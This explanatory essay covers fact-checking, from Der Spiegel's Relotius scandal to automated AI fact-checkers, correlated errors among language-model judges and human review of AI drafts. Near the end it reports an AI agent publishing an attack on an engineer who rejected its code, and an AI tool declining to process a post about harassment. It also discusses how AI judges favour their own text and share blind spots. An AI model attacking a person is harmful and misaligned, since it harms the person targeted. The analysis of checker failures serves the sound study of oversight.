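Cuts to newspaper copy desks provide rough evidence of the value of editing. Between early 2005 and mid-2008, the Washington Post went from about 75 full-time copy editors to 43, and its ombudsman, Andrew Alexander, reported in 2009 that errors had increased. Manning Pynn, public editor of the Orlando Sentinel, had written much the same in 2007 after his paper lost many of its experienced editors. Craig Silverman discusses both columns in Columbia Journalism Review's *The Copy Editing Equation* (2009), but points out that the papers were also losing reporters while producing more material, including blogs and breaking news for their websites. Tired reporters writing more stories would make more mistakes even if the copy desk had stayed the same size.

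Slightly stronger evidence comes from the mid-1990s, when a few regional American papers broke up their copy desks and moved the editors onto reporting or production teams. John Russial, a journalism professor and former newspaper editor, recalled in an essay for Poynter (2017) that too many mistakes appeared in print and that some of the papers soon began rebuilding their desks. Managers seldom reverse a cost-saving measure without reason, so they had probably noticed real damage. But Russial was arguing against the New York Times' plan to dismantle its own copy desk, and he gave no error counts.

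*Outsourced credibility?* (2016), by Justin Martin and Ralph Martins, compared the corrections five daily papers printed in the year before and the year after they moved copy editing out of the newsroom. The Hartford Courant, the Raleigh News & Observer, the Winston-Salem Journal and the Newport News Daily Press handed the work to their parent companies, and the Toronto Star hired an outside firm. According to the American Press Institute, corrections fell at the Daily Press, rose at the News & Observer and did not change at the other three.

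The types of error hardly changed either. Across the five papers, corrections of numbers and arithmetic fell from 312 to 259, and corrections of times and dates rose from 151 to 178. An increase of 27 on a base that small could easily be chance. The results give little support to many journalists' fear that editors in another city would miss local errors, such as a misnamed street. They don't show that a paper can do without copy editors, because all five still had them.

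Because newspapers correct so few of their errors, the number of corrections they print can fall even when errors rise. Suppose a paper publishes 10,000 errors in a year and corrects 3 percent of them, or 300. Its editing then gets worse, and errors rise by 10 percent. If it still corrects 3 percent, it prints 330 corrections, but that increase is too small to distinguish from chance, since the margin of error on the difference is about 49. If the paper also has fewer people to handle complaints and corrects only 2.5 percent, the number of corrections falls to 275.

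Martin and Martins found no sign that any of the five papers had changed its corrections policy, which removes one possible distortion. But they could not randomly assign articles to the two groups of editors, so something else may have changed at the same time as the editing. The American Press Institute suggests a better test, in which an in-house editor and an outside editor correct the same article and their corrections are compared. The test would be better still if the researchers knew the article's errors in advance.

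### Planting errors to test the checkers

Medical journals have tested peer reviewers, the outside experts who read a paper before a journal accepts it, by planting errors. In 1998 Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper and sent it to established reviewers. According to *The Peer Review Process*, none of them found more than five, and quite a few found none.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (*What errors do peer reviewers detect*, 2008) ran a larger version with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. They put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers, and between 418 and 522 reviewers read each paper. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, reviewers found on average between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine major errors, so they missed about 70 percent. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* reports that in another test,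 with a fictitious paper, 68 percent of reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

Schroter and colleagues also randomly assigned the reviewers to one of two kinds of training or to none, to test whether training helped. Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. This suggests that telling checkers to be more careful will not achieve much.

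The experiments don't show that Der Spiegel's checkers also miss 70 percent, because peer reviewers do a different job. A reviewer mainly judges whether a paper deserves publication, and one who has found two fatal flaws may see no reason to look for a third. Reviewers don't normally look up each statement, and they often have only the paper to go on. Errors in a study's design are also harder to establish than a wrong date. In a newsroom, the closest counterpart to a peer reviewer is an editor who reads a story for weaknesses. Such an editor could catch the wrong percentage in the bus story but not the wrong date. The experiments are a reason not to rely on that kind of reading, even by experts, but they are much weaker evidence about checks against sources.

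A newsroom could test its checkers by planting errors in its own proofs, just as an auditor can to test a judge, as long as someone kept a list and removed any missed errors before printing. To test an automated checker, the planted errors would have to resemble those the AI system actually makes. A checker that spots a random wrong year may still miss an outdated bus fare, which was correct until recently and still appears on many websites.

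### How Claas Relotius got past the checkers

The errors discussed so far were honest ones, but Claas Relotius, a reporter at Der Spiegel, made things up. About 60 of his texts went through the system described above and appeared in the magazine and on its website, and he won around 40 awards. Brigitte Fehrle, one of the three members of the commission that investigated him, writes in *The shock* that almost all the texts turned out to be incorrect or completely falsified.

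The checkers compared what they could with the archive and other outside sources, which works for facts such as a town's population or the date of an election. But Relotius wrote reportage, which is built on scenes that only the reporter has witnessed. Clemens Höges, another member of the commission, argued that it is hard to fully verify "what a man in the desert did one night", according to Columbia Journalism Review's *How Der Spiegel was deceived by a fabulist* (2019). The magazine's rules allowed for this by requiring less verification of places and social settings in reportage than of statements in a news story.

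Der Spiegel's procedure required checkers to mark statements they could not verify and to tell the author about them. An invented scene should have collected many of these marks, but the author being told was Relotius, who had invented the scenes himself. The magazine's first guidelines, from 1949, were stricter and advised leaving out information when in doubt, which would have removed most of what made his stories famous if applied literally.

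He also manipulated the people who checked his work. According to the commission's report in Der Spiegel, he drew their attention to trivial problems by asking them to recheck a detail he was "unsure" about, and told them not to bother with another because he had it from the local police. When nobody could verify a claim, he cited his own observations or files he said he had seen. He registered email addresses and Facebook accounts for people he had invented. When colleagues asked for notes or recordings, he said he had lost or forgotten them.

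Most of the department's checkers worked in specialist teams, but one man had checked the reportage desk's stories since 2001, whatever their country or subject. His colleagues noticed that he rarely asked the specialists for help and that his proofs came back with very few corrections. When they rechecked Relotius's texts after the scandal, they found many ordinary factual errors that he had missed. The department's managers concluded that very careful checking could have exposed the fraud if the checker had been sceptical from the start. Checkers did not need to verify the man in the desert if they could find enough mistakes in the details around him.

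The fact-checking department made other people less watchful. In April 2017 a team from Spiegel TV went to Iraq to film a boy from one of Relotius's stories. They found that his name and prison differed from those in the story, and that the other boy in it was probably not his brother. Relotius explained the discrepancies away, and the team dropped the matter, partly because they assumed that the checkers had verified the story. Several layers of editing can be weaker than they look when each relies on the others.

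Readers noticed problems too. In 2015 one of them checked a Relotius story with a Google search and emailed a calm, detailed list of errors. The editor-in-chief's office forwarded the email to Relotius and the head of the reportage desk, but nobody replied. Relotius also tried to prevent English translations of several stories, including one about Fergus Falls, Minnesota. This made the town's residents, who were the most likely to recognise a false account, less likely to read it. One resident complained on Twitter anyway, but nobody at the magazine saw the message.

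### How Juan Moreno exposed him

In November 2018 Juan Moreno, a freelance reporter, had to write a story with Relotius about migrants and an armed militia on the US-Mexico border. Moreno covered the migrants and Relotius the militia. When Moreno saw the photographs chosen for the militia half, he searched American media and found that the New York Times had identified the main character, "Chris Jaeger", as Chris Maloof.

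Moreno sent his evidence to the desk's fact-checker, who replied that he was responsible only for normal verification and otherwise had to believe the author. Moreno then went to the head of the desk, Matthias Geyer, who warned him that he was about to destroy either a colleague or himself. Geyer passed the written evidence to Relotius and asked for a response, which gave Relotius time to make one up.

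On 30 November Moreno drove about 700 kilometres from Las Vegas to Arizona to see Tim Foley, another member of the militia in the story. Foley said on camera that he did not know Relotius, and contradicted one detail of the story after another. A few days later Maloof said the same and held up his hands, which lacked the tattoos Relotius had described.

Foley's wife had emailed Relotius to ask how he could write a long story about the militia without having been there. Relotius altered her email to make it seem to confirm that he had met her husband, and showed it to his editors on his phone. Ullrich Fichtner, the incoming editor handling the case, thought it cast doubt on the videos. To show how easily Relotius could have forged his evidence, Moreno had a friend set up an email address one digit different from that of another supposed militiaman, and sent the newsroom an absurd confession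 from it. On 13 December the magazine opened Relotius's work account and found the original email, and he confessed.

The commission thought that the magazine could have exposed Relotius almost four weeks earlier. Moreno's email of 18 November included a link to Maloof's Instagram profile, so an editor could have written to Maloof and asked whether he knew Relotius. An editor could also have asked the photographer who was in the picture. Either check would have taken minutes and produced evidence that Relotius did not control, unlike a second conversation with him.

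### What the inquiry recommended

The commission proposed that an app choose a page of the magazine at random each week. The checkers would investigate the story on that page much more thoroughly, asking for notes, photographs, recordings and the contact details of the people in it. A reporter like Relotius would know that he would eventually be caught.

A rough calculation supports this. If an issue contained 50 texts and each was equally likely to be drawn, a reporter who published 60 forged texts would have about a 70 percent chance of seeing at least one drawn (1 − 0.98⁶⁰). The chance would be higher for long stories, because they fill more pages. Checkers would still have to recognise the forgery, but it would be far harder to get through the deep check than the ordinary one.

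The same lottery would pick another text each week that the department would not check, so every author would have to work as if nobody would catch their mistakes. The commission proposed this bold step to address the worry about careless writers, accepting some extra errors in the unchecked text in the hope of fewer in the others.

Other proposals addressed specific failures in the case. Reporters should document their research fully and keep the material for at least two years. Specialist checkers should handle reportage, as they did every other kind of story, a change the department had already made. Someone other than the author should investigate reports of errors, and an ombuds office should hear from readers and staff whose warnings had not been acted on elsewhere. Fehrle wrote three years later that the magazine had adopted stricter rules and set up the office. She thought such a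 fraud was no longer possible if people followed the rules, but conceded that a pessimist might say only that faking had become harder. No error rates from before and after the changes have been published, so it is unclear whether ordinary mistakes also became rarer.

Lucas Graves, a researcher at Oxford University, cautioned against redesigning everything around one fraud. He told the Bangor Daily News that fact-checking is not designed to catch deliberate fabrication, which is very rare, and that checkers often have no time to speak to sources again. He favoured contacting some sources after publication, even when nobody had complained. This would work like Charnley's 1936 questionnaires and would catch honest errors as well as fraud.

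### What a check depends on

A language model can cause the same problem as Relotius without being dishonest, by producing a plausible quotation that nobody said. A checker who looks only at whether the text is convincing will let it through, so the check has to use evidence from outside the draft. If a chatbot has searched the web, an automated checker can open the pages it cites and compare them with the answer. The checker should fetch those pages itself, because a summary or quotation supplied by the model that wrote the draft is no more independent than an email on Relotius's phone. If the answer came from the model alone, there are no source notes to request, and the checker has to find its own evidence.

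Even a real source may be wrong. One of Relotius's stories concerned an Englishwoman who had used an old grenade as a vase for years. The grenade existed, but he wrongly wrote that it was live when she called the police, apparently because British newspapers had made the same mistake. A checker who consulted those newspapers would have found the error confirmed several times. This is a shared blind spot, an error that writer and checker both miss for the same reason. The same can happen when an AI system searches the web for the bus fare and several travel sites have copied the same old price. Janssen's preference for original documents is a sensible defence, and it would be easy to write into a checker's instructions. The checker would look for the transit agency's price list first and would not count five copies of a travel guide as five sources.

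Even at Der Spiegel, checkers got four hours for a long story that reporters sometimes had weeks to work on. Software can look up many statements at once, so an AI company could check far more text than any magazine, but it would be limited by the cost of the searches and by how long users will wait for an answer. A company that can't check everything will also have to set priorities. It could adopt Der Spiegel's order, which starts with dates, names and quotations, but it should put first any statements that could lose readers money or harm their health, even if they take longer to verify.

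A checker also needs the power to stop a text or at least get it changed. At Der Spiegel the author could refuse a correction. One checker told the commission that, shortly before printing, editors quite often wanted facts bent until the text was "only just no longer wrong", to save a thesis they had already presented at a meeting. Those who have the power to stop a text also need to use it. Two weeks after Moreno's first warning, the magazine printed a cover story on climate change that included scenes by Relotius from the Pacific island nation of Kiribati, where he had never been. Geyer knew about the accusation and could have held the story or cut those passages, but did neither.

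An AI company can avoid this kind of hesitation by programming the system to withhold any statement that the checker marks as false. It is harder to decide what to do with statements that the checker can't verify. Releasing them all would repeat Der Spiegel's mistake with the invented scenes, but blocking them all would suppress many true statements, and users may switch to a chatbot with looser checks. For the bus fare, a reasonable compromise would be to give the $2.00 with its date and add that the system could not confirm it is still current.

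The last requirement is independence from the author. Der Spiegel was less strict about this than The New Yorker, because its checkers also did research for the writers. Axel Pult, the department's deputy head, told Columbia Journalism Review that they were roughly researchers from Monday to Wednesday and fact-checkers on Thursday and Friday. He saw no conflict of interest as long as nobody checked their own writing, and thought it helped to know the sources already. He also said the relationship with the author became more adversarial once checking began. The New Yorker's checkers mostly refuse to help with research, though the reason Canby gives is that writers would ask for so much that no time would be left for checking.

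Pult has a point, because a checker who knows the subject will work faster and notice more. But someone who chose the sources is badly placed to doubt them later, and the Relotius case showed how much harder doubt becomes when the author is also a well-liked colleague. Fehrle writes that the reportage desk misinterpreted mutual control as mistrust. An automated checker has no friendships or career to protect. If the same model wrote the answer, however, the checker has learned from the same text and will probably rate the same false statements as likely.

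## Building automated checks that fail independently

The simplest automated checker is a language model that reads a whole answer and reports whether it is correct. It easily misses one wrong detail among many right ones. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) attributes this to judging the text as a whole. Most automated checkers therefore check a text statement by statement, much as Der Spiegel's staff do with a page proof.

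### One statement at a time

Suppose that in mid-April, two weeks after the bus fare rose to $2.50, a chatbot drafts this answer: "A single ride costs $2.00. The council has voted to raise it by 25 percent from 1 May. Children under five ride free." The checker splits the draft into statements and rewrites each one to make sense on its own, for example by replacing "it" with the fare. It then searches for evidence on each statement and judges whether the evidence supports the statement, contradicts it or is inconclusive.

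| Statement | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A single ride on the city's buses costs $2.00 in mid-April. | Transit agency's price list: $2.50 | Contradicted |
| The city council has voted to raise the single fare by 25 percent. | Council's resolution: from $2.00 to $2.50 | Supported |
| The rise takes effect on 1 May. | Council's resolution: 1 April | Contradicted |
| Children under five ride free on the city's buses. | Nothing relevant | Unverifiable |

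The system then has to act on these verdicts. It can use the evidence to revise the two false statements, and either withhold the unconfirmed statement about children or add a warning to it. The passenger would read that a single ride has cost $2.50 since 1 April, and that the system could not confirm whether young children ride free. The checker should also check the revised sentences, since a revision can introduce a new error.

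### How often each step fails

Splitting an answer into separate statements is the most reliable step. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers compared 410 extracted statements with the 15 answers they came from. Only one statement misrepresented its answer, and another 13 (3.2 percent) made no sense without the surrounding text.

Even a rare mistake at this step can do damage, because the model that splits the text may silently correct an error in it. If the draft gives the fare as $2.00 and the list of statements gives the correct fare, $2.50, the checker will approve a statement that the draft doesn't contain. The system in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* copies statements word for word to prevent this. A splitter that has to replace words such as "it" should change nothing else.

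Splitting a text into smaller parts does not always help. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) proposes that it helps only when the checker finds evidence for each part and judges the parts reliably, and can otherwise make the final verdict worse. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, therefore keep simple sentences whole and check the parts separately only in complicated ones. Their system still returned no verdict on 13.5 percent of the sentences that needed one when it used GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, so any errors in those sentences would go unchecked.

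An automated checker can find the right evidence and still fail to use it. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model 293 claims from three public test collections. At first the model searched only small sets of passages that human annotators had already selected, which made the evidence easy to find. It received the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. Yet it wrongly labelled 34 claims as lacking evidence, even though it had the complete evidence for 33 of them.

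One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The checker found a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions and concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was false, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. A software rule detected that no passage backed this verdict and changed it to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

Pavlíček's team then had the model search all of Wikipedia, or hundreds of archived web pages per claim, and its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points. Letting it search repeatedly did not recover the loss. Even with the small stores, it scored only 65 percent on real-world claims, while labeling every claim false would have scored 66 percent. A larger model would probably do better, but another search won't help any model that already has the right page and misreads it.

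But a more precise second search can help. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini ten search results per sentence, it caught 16 percent of the unsupported sentences. With twenty results it caught only 11 percent, perhaps because the extra results were mostly noise. Searching again for only the parts it couldn't verify raised the figure to 52 percent.

### How well whole checkers do

The best-known early checker is SAFE, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. It splits an answer into single facts, runs several Google searches for each fact and judges it from the short extracts in the results. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), SAFE agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 84.5 percent of the time. A newer checker reached 89.3 percent with one search per fact.

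SAFE does much worse on difficult material. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on 621 statements from AI-written research reports in fields such as public health and environmental engineering. SAFE judged 55.9 percent of them correctly, while approving every statement would have been right about 62 percent of the time. The paper's own checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, plans several searches and looks in each document it finds for answers to detailed questions. With GPT-5, it judged 87.2 percent of the statements correctly, the best result in the comparison.

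An accuracy figure combines two kinds of mistake, passing an unsupported statement and flagging a supported one. The table below separates them. The first three rows follow from the accuracy, precision and recall Huang and colleagues published, and the last two come from the ElementCheck tests on chatbot answers. "Unsupported" covers statements that the evidence either contradicts or leaves open.

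| Checker | Model | Unsupported statements caught | Supported statements wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | GPT-4.1 | 80% | 59% |
| GPT-Researcher | GPT-4.1 | 22% | 1% |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-5 | 80% | 8% |
| ElementCheck | GPT-4o-mini | 56% | 13% |
| ElementCheck | GPT-5.1 | 80% | 33% |

SAFE catches as many unsupported statements as DeepFact-Eval, but only because it rejects most statements. It tends to call a statement unsupported when its search fails. GPT-Researcher, a research agent that Huang's team repurposed as a checker, has the opposite fault and accepts documents as support when they are merely on the right topic. A company could make SAFE look as good as DeepFact-Eval by publishing only the catch rate.

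DeepFact-Eval's measured accuracy may be somewhat too high. Experts revised the test's answer key over several rounds, partly in response to DeepFact-Eval's own verdicts, so the key may have shifted towards its way of reasoning. The checker is also expensive. With GPT-4.1 it cost $1.16 per statement. Checking related statements in groups of ten reduced that to 21 cents but lowered accuracy from 83.4 to 76.3 percent.

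### The cost of false alarms

Most statements in a reasonably good answer are true, so a checker that wrongly flags even a small share of them will raise many false alarms. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 statements are false, and that a checker catches 80 percent of the false ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the true ones. It catches 40 errors but also flags about 48 true statements, so fewer than half of its 88 flags are right. If it wrongly flagged 8 percent of true statements, as DeepFact-Eval did, about a third of its flags would be right. If it wrongly flagged 33 percent, as ElementCheck did with GPT-5.1, about one in nine would be right.

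The flags also become less reliable as the chatbot improves. If only 10 of the 1,000 statements are false, the original checker raises 8 correct flags and about 50 wrong ones. A checker that was useful last year may now remove more true statements than false ones without having changed.

The harm from false alarms depends on what the system does with a flagged statement. If the check wrongly flags 5 percent of correct statements, and these errors are independent, a system that withholds any answer containing a flag will withhold about 40 percent of completely correct ten-statement answers (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Withholding only the flagged statement does less damage, and adding a warning does even less. But readers who see many needless warnings may start to ignore them.

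A flag can also trigger a slower and better check. DeepFact-Eval costs $1.16 per statement, so running it on all 1,000 statements would cost $1,160, while running it on only the 88 flagged ones would cost about $102. Checking only the flagged statements would clear many of the true ones that were wrongly flagged, but it could not find the 10 errors that the first checker had passed.

To find those, a second checker has to look at everything, and the company has to decide what to do when the two disagree. Suppose the second checker is as good as the first and their mistakes are unrelated. If the system acts when either checker flags a statement, it catches 48 of the 50 errors but wrongly flags about 93 true statements. If it acts only when both do, it catches 32 errors and wrongly flags two or three true statements. If the two checkers always made the same mistakes, either rule would catch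 40 errors and wrongly flag about 48 true statements, the same as one checker alone.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose 100 errors reach two checkers in turn, and each checker misses 40 percent. If their misses are unrelated, the first lets 40 errors through and the second misses 40 percent of those, so 16 remain. If both miss the same errors, the second checker catches nothing new and 40 remain.

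Real checkers fall somewhere in between. For two checkers with the same miss rate *m*, the share of errors that both miss is

*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*),

where *r* is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if they coincide. With a miss rate of 0.4 and a correlation of 0.5, the share is 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.28, so 28 errors remain. If layered editing is a series of nets, as George Johnson put it, *r* measures how far the holes line up.

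Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for checkers with different miss rates:

*m*₁*m*₂ + *r* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

The share of errors that two checkers both miss can't exceed the lower of their individual miss rates. If one misses 10 percent of errors and the other 5 percent, both will miss 0.5 percent if their misses are independent, and up to 5 percent if their misses overlap as much as possible. Two pairs of checkers with the same individual miss rates can therefore differ tenfold in the share of errors they both miss.

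Fewer errors will get past two checkers if the checkers are made more different or if each is made better. Suppose each misses 40 percent of errors and the correlation between their misses is 0.36, so that about 25 of every 100 errors get past both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that to 22, while lowering both miss rates to 30 percent, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 17. It would therefore be a mistake to accept a much weaker second checker just because it is different.

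### How similar models' mistakes are

Language models learn from much the same text and make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 questions with one right and three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, where the questions usually had more options, the figure was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent by chance.

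A model used as a checker will miss an error it would have made itself, but if it would have made a different error, its answer may at least differ from the writer's.

Kim's team found that models from the same company made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, which have no publicly stated connection, picked the same wrong option almost every time they both erred. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models using a measure that adjusts for accuracy, and also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Both results come mainly from multiple-choice tests, which may not reflect how models err when they write freely.

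Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a task closer to fact-checking. Nine models from seven companies read pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, much as a checker compares a statement with a source. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.39. By a standard formula, nine judges with that correlation are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation would not raise this above 2.6.

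The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong in 9.1 percent of cases; if their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02 percent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Kohli's figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some of the "errors" were matters of opinion. But even on pairs where at least 80 percent of the people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

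Maths problems avoid this difficulty because their answers are not matters of opinion. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 of them to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, from 21 providers. Every model failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 percent. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.3 percent, so testing checkers two at a time can understate how often a whole panel fails together. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent.

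Asking one model the same question many times cannot replace a second checker, because it does not expose errors the model repeats. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, drew 50 answers per question from each model. In one comparison on graduate-level science questions, 48 percent of the highly consistent results were wrong.

### Favouring their own text

A model may also rate text more highly if it wrote the text or could have written it. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, the marks overstated the accuracy of weaker models, particularly those from the same company as the marking model.

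Goel and colleagues had nine models mark written answers from 39 others without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model in the same family, as correct, compared with 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51 percent to Qwen2.5-7B's 41. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and this held after Goel's team adjusted for accuracy.

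A model can show self-preference simply because it shares the mistakes it is judging. Without an answer key, it compares each answer with the one it would have given, so it approves those mistakes. Some of the reported bias may also come from how researchers measure it. On a set of maths problems, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) found that an added control reduced the measured self-preference of Qwen 2.5 7B from 46.6 to 18.9 percent, and that of Llama 3.3 70B from 29.4 to 4.4 percent.

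One remedy is to hide who wrote the text, which takes more than removing the name because models can often recognise their own writing. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, reduced self-preference by replacing a few words with synonyms before showing answers to the judge. But when they removed more of the differences in style, self-preference returned, which suggests that models also recognise their text by its content.

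Disguising the text takes little effort, but it protects only weakly against factual errors. A checker that has wrongly learned that the bus fare is $2.00 will approve that figure no matter who seems to have written it. Rewording a statement can also change its meaning, so the checker would need one version to judge the style and another to check the facts.

### Making the second check different

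Choosing a checker from another developer, as many companies would do first, helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge true and false statements, and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another way of reading the verdicts it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. In the typical pair, the second model exposed only about two-fifths of the better model's errors.

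Kohli's results suggest the same thing, since the three most strongly correlated pairs each consisted of models from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) is more encouraging. It compared agreement among several models with a single model's verdict as ways to choose between candidate answers. Agreement did better across seven tests of maths, science and general knowledge, in one case raising accuracy from 63.3 to 83.3 percent. This is compatible with the other findings, because a panel can beat an ordinary judge without beating the best one. Chen likewise found that a varied group of models did better than a single model of similar quality used repeatedly, but that combining models rarely beat the best one.

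A company should therefore choose the most accurate checker it can afford, then look for a second that misses different errors. It could test candidates by planting known errors in sample answers. The developer's name is a poor guide to whether two checkers will miss different errors. In the pairs that Gorbett's team tested, both models accepted between 0.5 and 29 percent of false statements, depending on the pair.

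Giving the checker different sources is probably more useful for facts like bus fares, because the checker can look up a fare instead of remembering it. Its query should leave out the draft's price, though, since a search for "bus fare $2.00" will tend to find pages that give the old price. The system in *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles written by a language model, searches only for the name of the article's subject, so that the article can't influence which evidence turns up. It also restricts the search to 133 selected sites.

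The second checker should also do its own search instead of relying on passages the first one selected. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) points out that a later check can reject or rescue a verdict but cannot add a passage that an earlier step left out. If the first checker never opened the price list, a second one that sees only the first one's notes will miss it too.

Separate sources protect against false beliefs but not against misreading. Kohli's judges had all the text they needed and still made similar mistakes. Nobody seems to have measured how much separate searches reduce shared errors in a complete checker. The case for them is good but rests mainly on reasoning, so a company should still test its own system.

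Ordinary software can check some statements without a language model. It can confirm that a quotation appears word for word on the cited page, or that a rise from $2.00 to $2.50 is 25 percent. Errors that a language model learned in training can't affect these checks, but the checks verify very little. For example, the council's resolution lists $2.00 as the old fare, so a rule that only looks for the number would pass an answer that gives $2.00 as the new fare.

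Rules can also do harm, as the Labor Day example showed. Pavlíček and colleagues used several to make their system cautious. One rejected a verdict of "supported" unless the model had also marked a passage as supporting it. On the real-world claims, these rules lowered accuracy by six points because they overturned correct verdicts. They checked whether the model had filled in its form consistently, rather than checking a number or a quotation.

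A more promising rule is to ask about a statement and its opposite. A model that accepts both "The fare rose before mid-April" and "The fare did not rise before mid-April" must be wrong about one of them, and software can detect this without knowing the answer. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, two models both accept 10 of 100 false statements, but in 6 of those cases they also accept the true opposite, so software can detect the error. In the other 4, the models accept the false statement and reject its opposite, so their answers contain no contradiction to detect.

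### Where people are still needed

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows mathematically that comparing checkers cannot reveal an error they all share. Finding such an error takes an outside reference, such as an official record or a person who checks a sample of statements.

People's mistakes are less alike than models' mistakes, but people's are still far from independent. Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, about twice the figure for the nine models.

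But they are not always more accurate. Huang's team had specialists with PhD-level training check statements from research reports in their own fields, and mixed in some statements whose correct verdicts the team already knew. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8 percent of these correctly. After three rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from increasingly good AI checkers, they judged 90.9 percent correctly.

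In the first of these rounds, the gain came from statements that the software had got right and the specialist had got wrong. Both had been wrong on about 11 percent of the statements, and the specialists corrected none of those in that round. Showing people the checker's evidence therefore improves their accuracy but does not remove the errors they share with it. A person spot-checking a simple fact, such as a bus fare, should look it up before seeing the checker's verdict. For a difficult scientific claim, the software's evidence may be too useful to withhold.

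Spot checks should include statements that every automated checker has passed, because those contain the undetected errors. In the earlier example with 1,000 statements, the checker passes about 912, of which 10 are false. A person who checks 100 of these at random will find about one error on average. Such checks can estimate the miss rate over time, but they leave nearly all the errors in place.

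People can find more false statements if software points them to the most doubtful ones. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on the models' internal activity to rank the statements that both models had accepted. Depending on the test set, between 31 and 48 percent of the tenth ranked most doubtful were false, compared with 5 to 18 percent of a random selection. The ranking was much less reliable on kinds of text the detector had not seen before. A company would still need some random checks to notice when its chatbot starts making a new kind of mistake.

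### What documents cannot settle

Huang's team describe their checker as a literature reviewer that can't run an experiment. It can only compare a statement with what others have published. The same limit applies to checking news. If a chatbot reports that a council member called the fare rise "shameful" in the corridor after the vote, the only way to be sure is to ask her or someone who was there.

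A checker at The New Yorker would telephone them. An automated checker can look for a recording or a newspaper report, but if it finds neither, it has to mark the quotation as unverifiable, and that kind of mark failed to stop Relotius. A company could let its software call or email people, but a council member may take a day to reply, and the passenger expects an answer within seconds. The council member would also soon stop replying if every question about bus fares led to another call. For statements that depend on a witness, an AI answer system will usually have to rely on the checking that a reporter or editor did before publication.

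## Putting a human editor over AI drafts

Many newsrooms now let AI prepare text if a journalist checks it before publication. The journalist can telephone a witness, which an automated checker usually can't, and has a reputation to lose. The EU's AI Act waives a labelling duty for AI text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. But human review reduces errors only if the journalist actually checks the text and catches most of the errors. In 2026, four publishers published AI errors even though they expected their journalists to check AI output.

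### Four failures

On 13 February the technology site Ars Technica ran a story that quoted Scott Shambaugh, a software engineer, as saying things he had never said. The story was about him and an AI agent that had published an attack on him after he rejected its code. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) reproduces the account of the reporter, Benj Edwards, who was working while ill. He had tried to use an AI tool to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's blog, but it would not process the post because it described harassment. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words, and quoted it without checking it against the blog.

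Shambaugh himself pointed out the mistake, according to Futurism's *Drawing Lines*. Two days after publication, Ars Technica replaced the story with a retraction, *Editor's Note* (2026), which conceded that the quotations broke the site's written policy. Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* points out that the editor-in-chief did not explain how the quotations got past editing. An editor reading the draft would probably have noticed nothing odd, since Shambaugh had written about the incident, but searching his post for the quoted words would have exposed the fabrication in about a minute.

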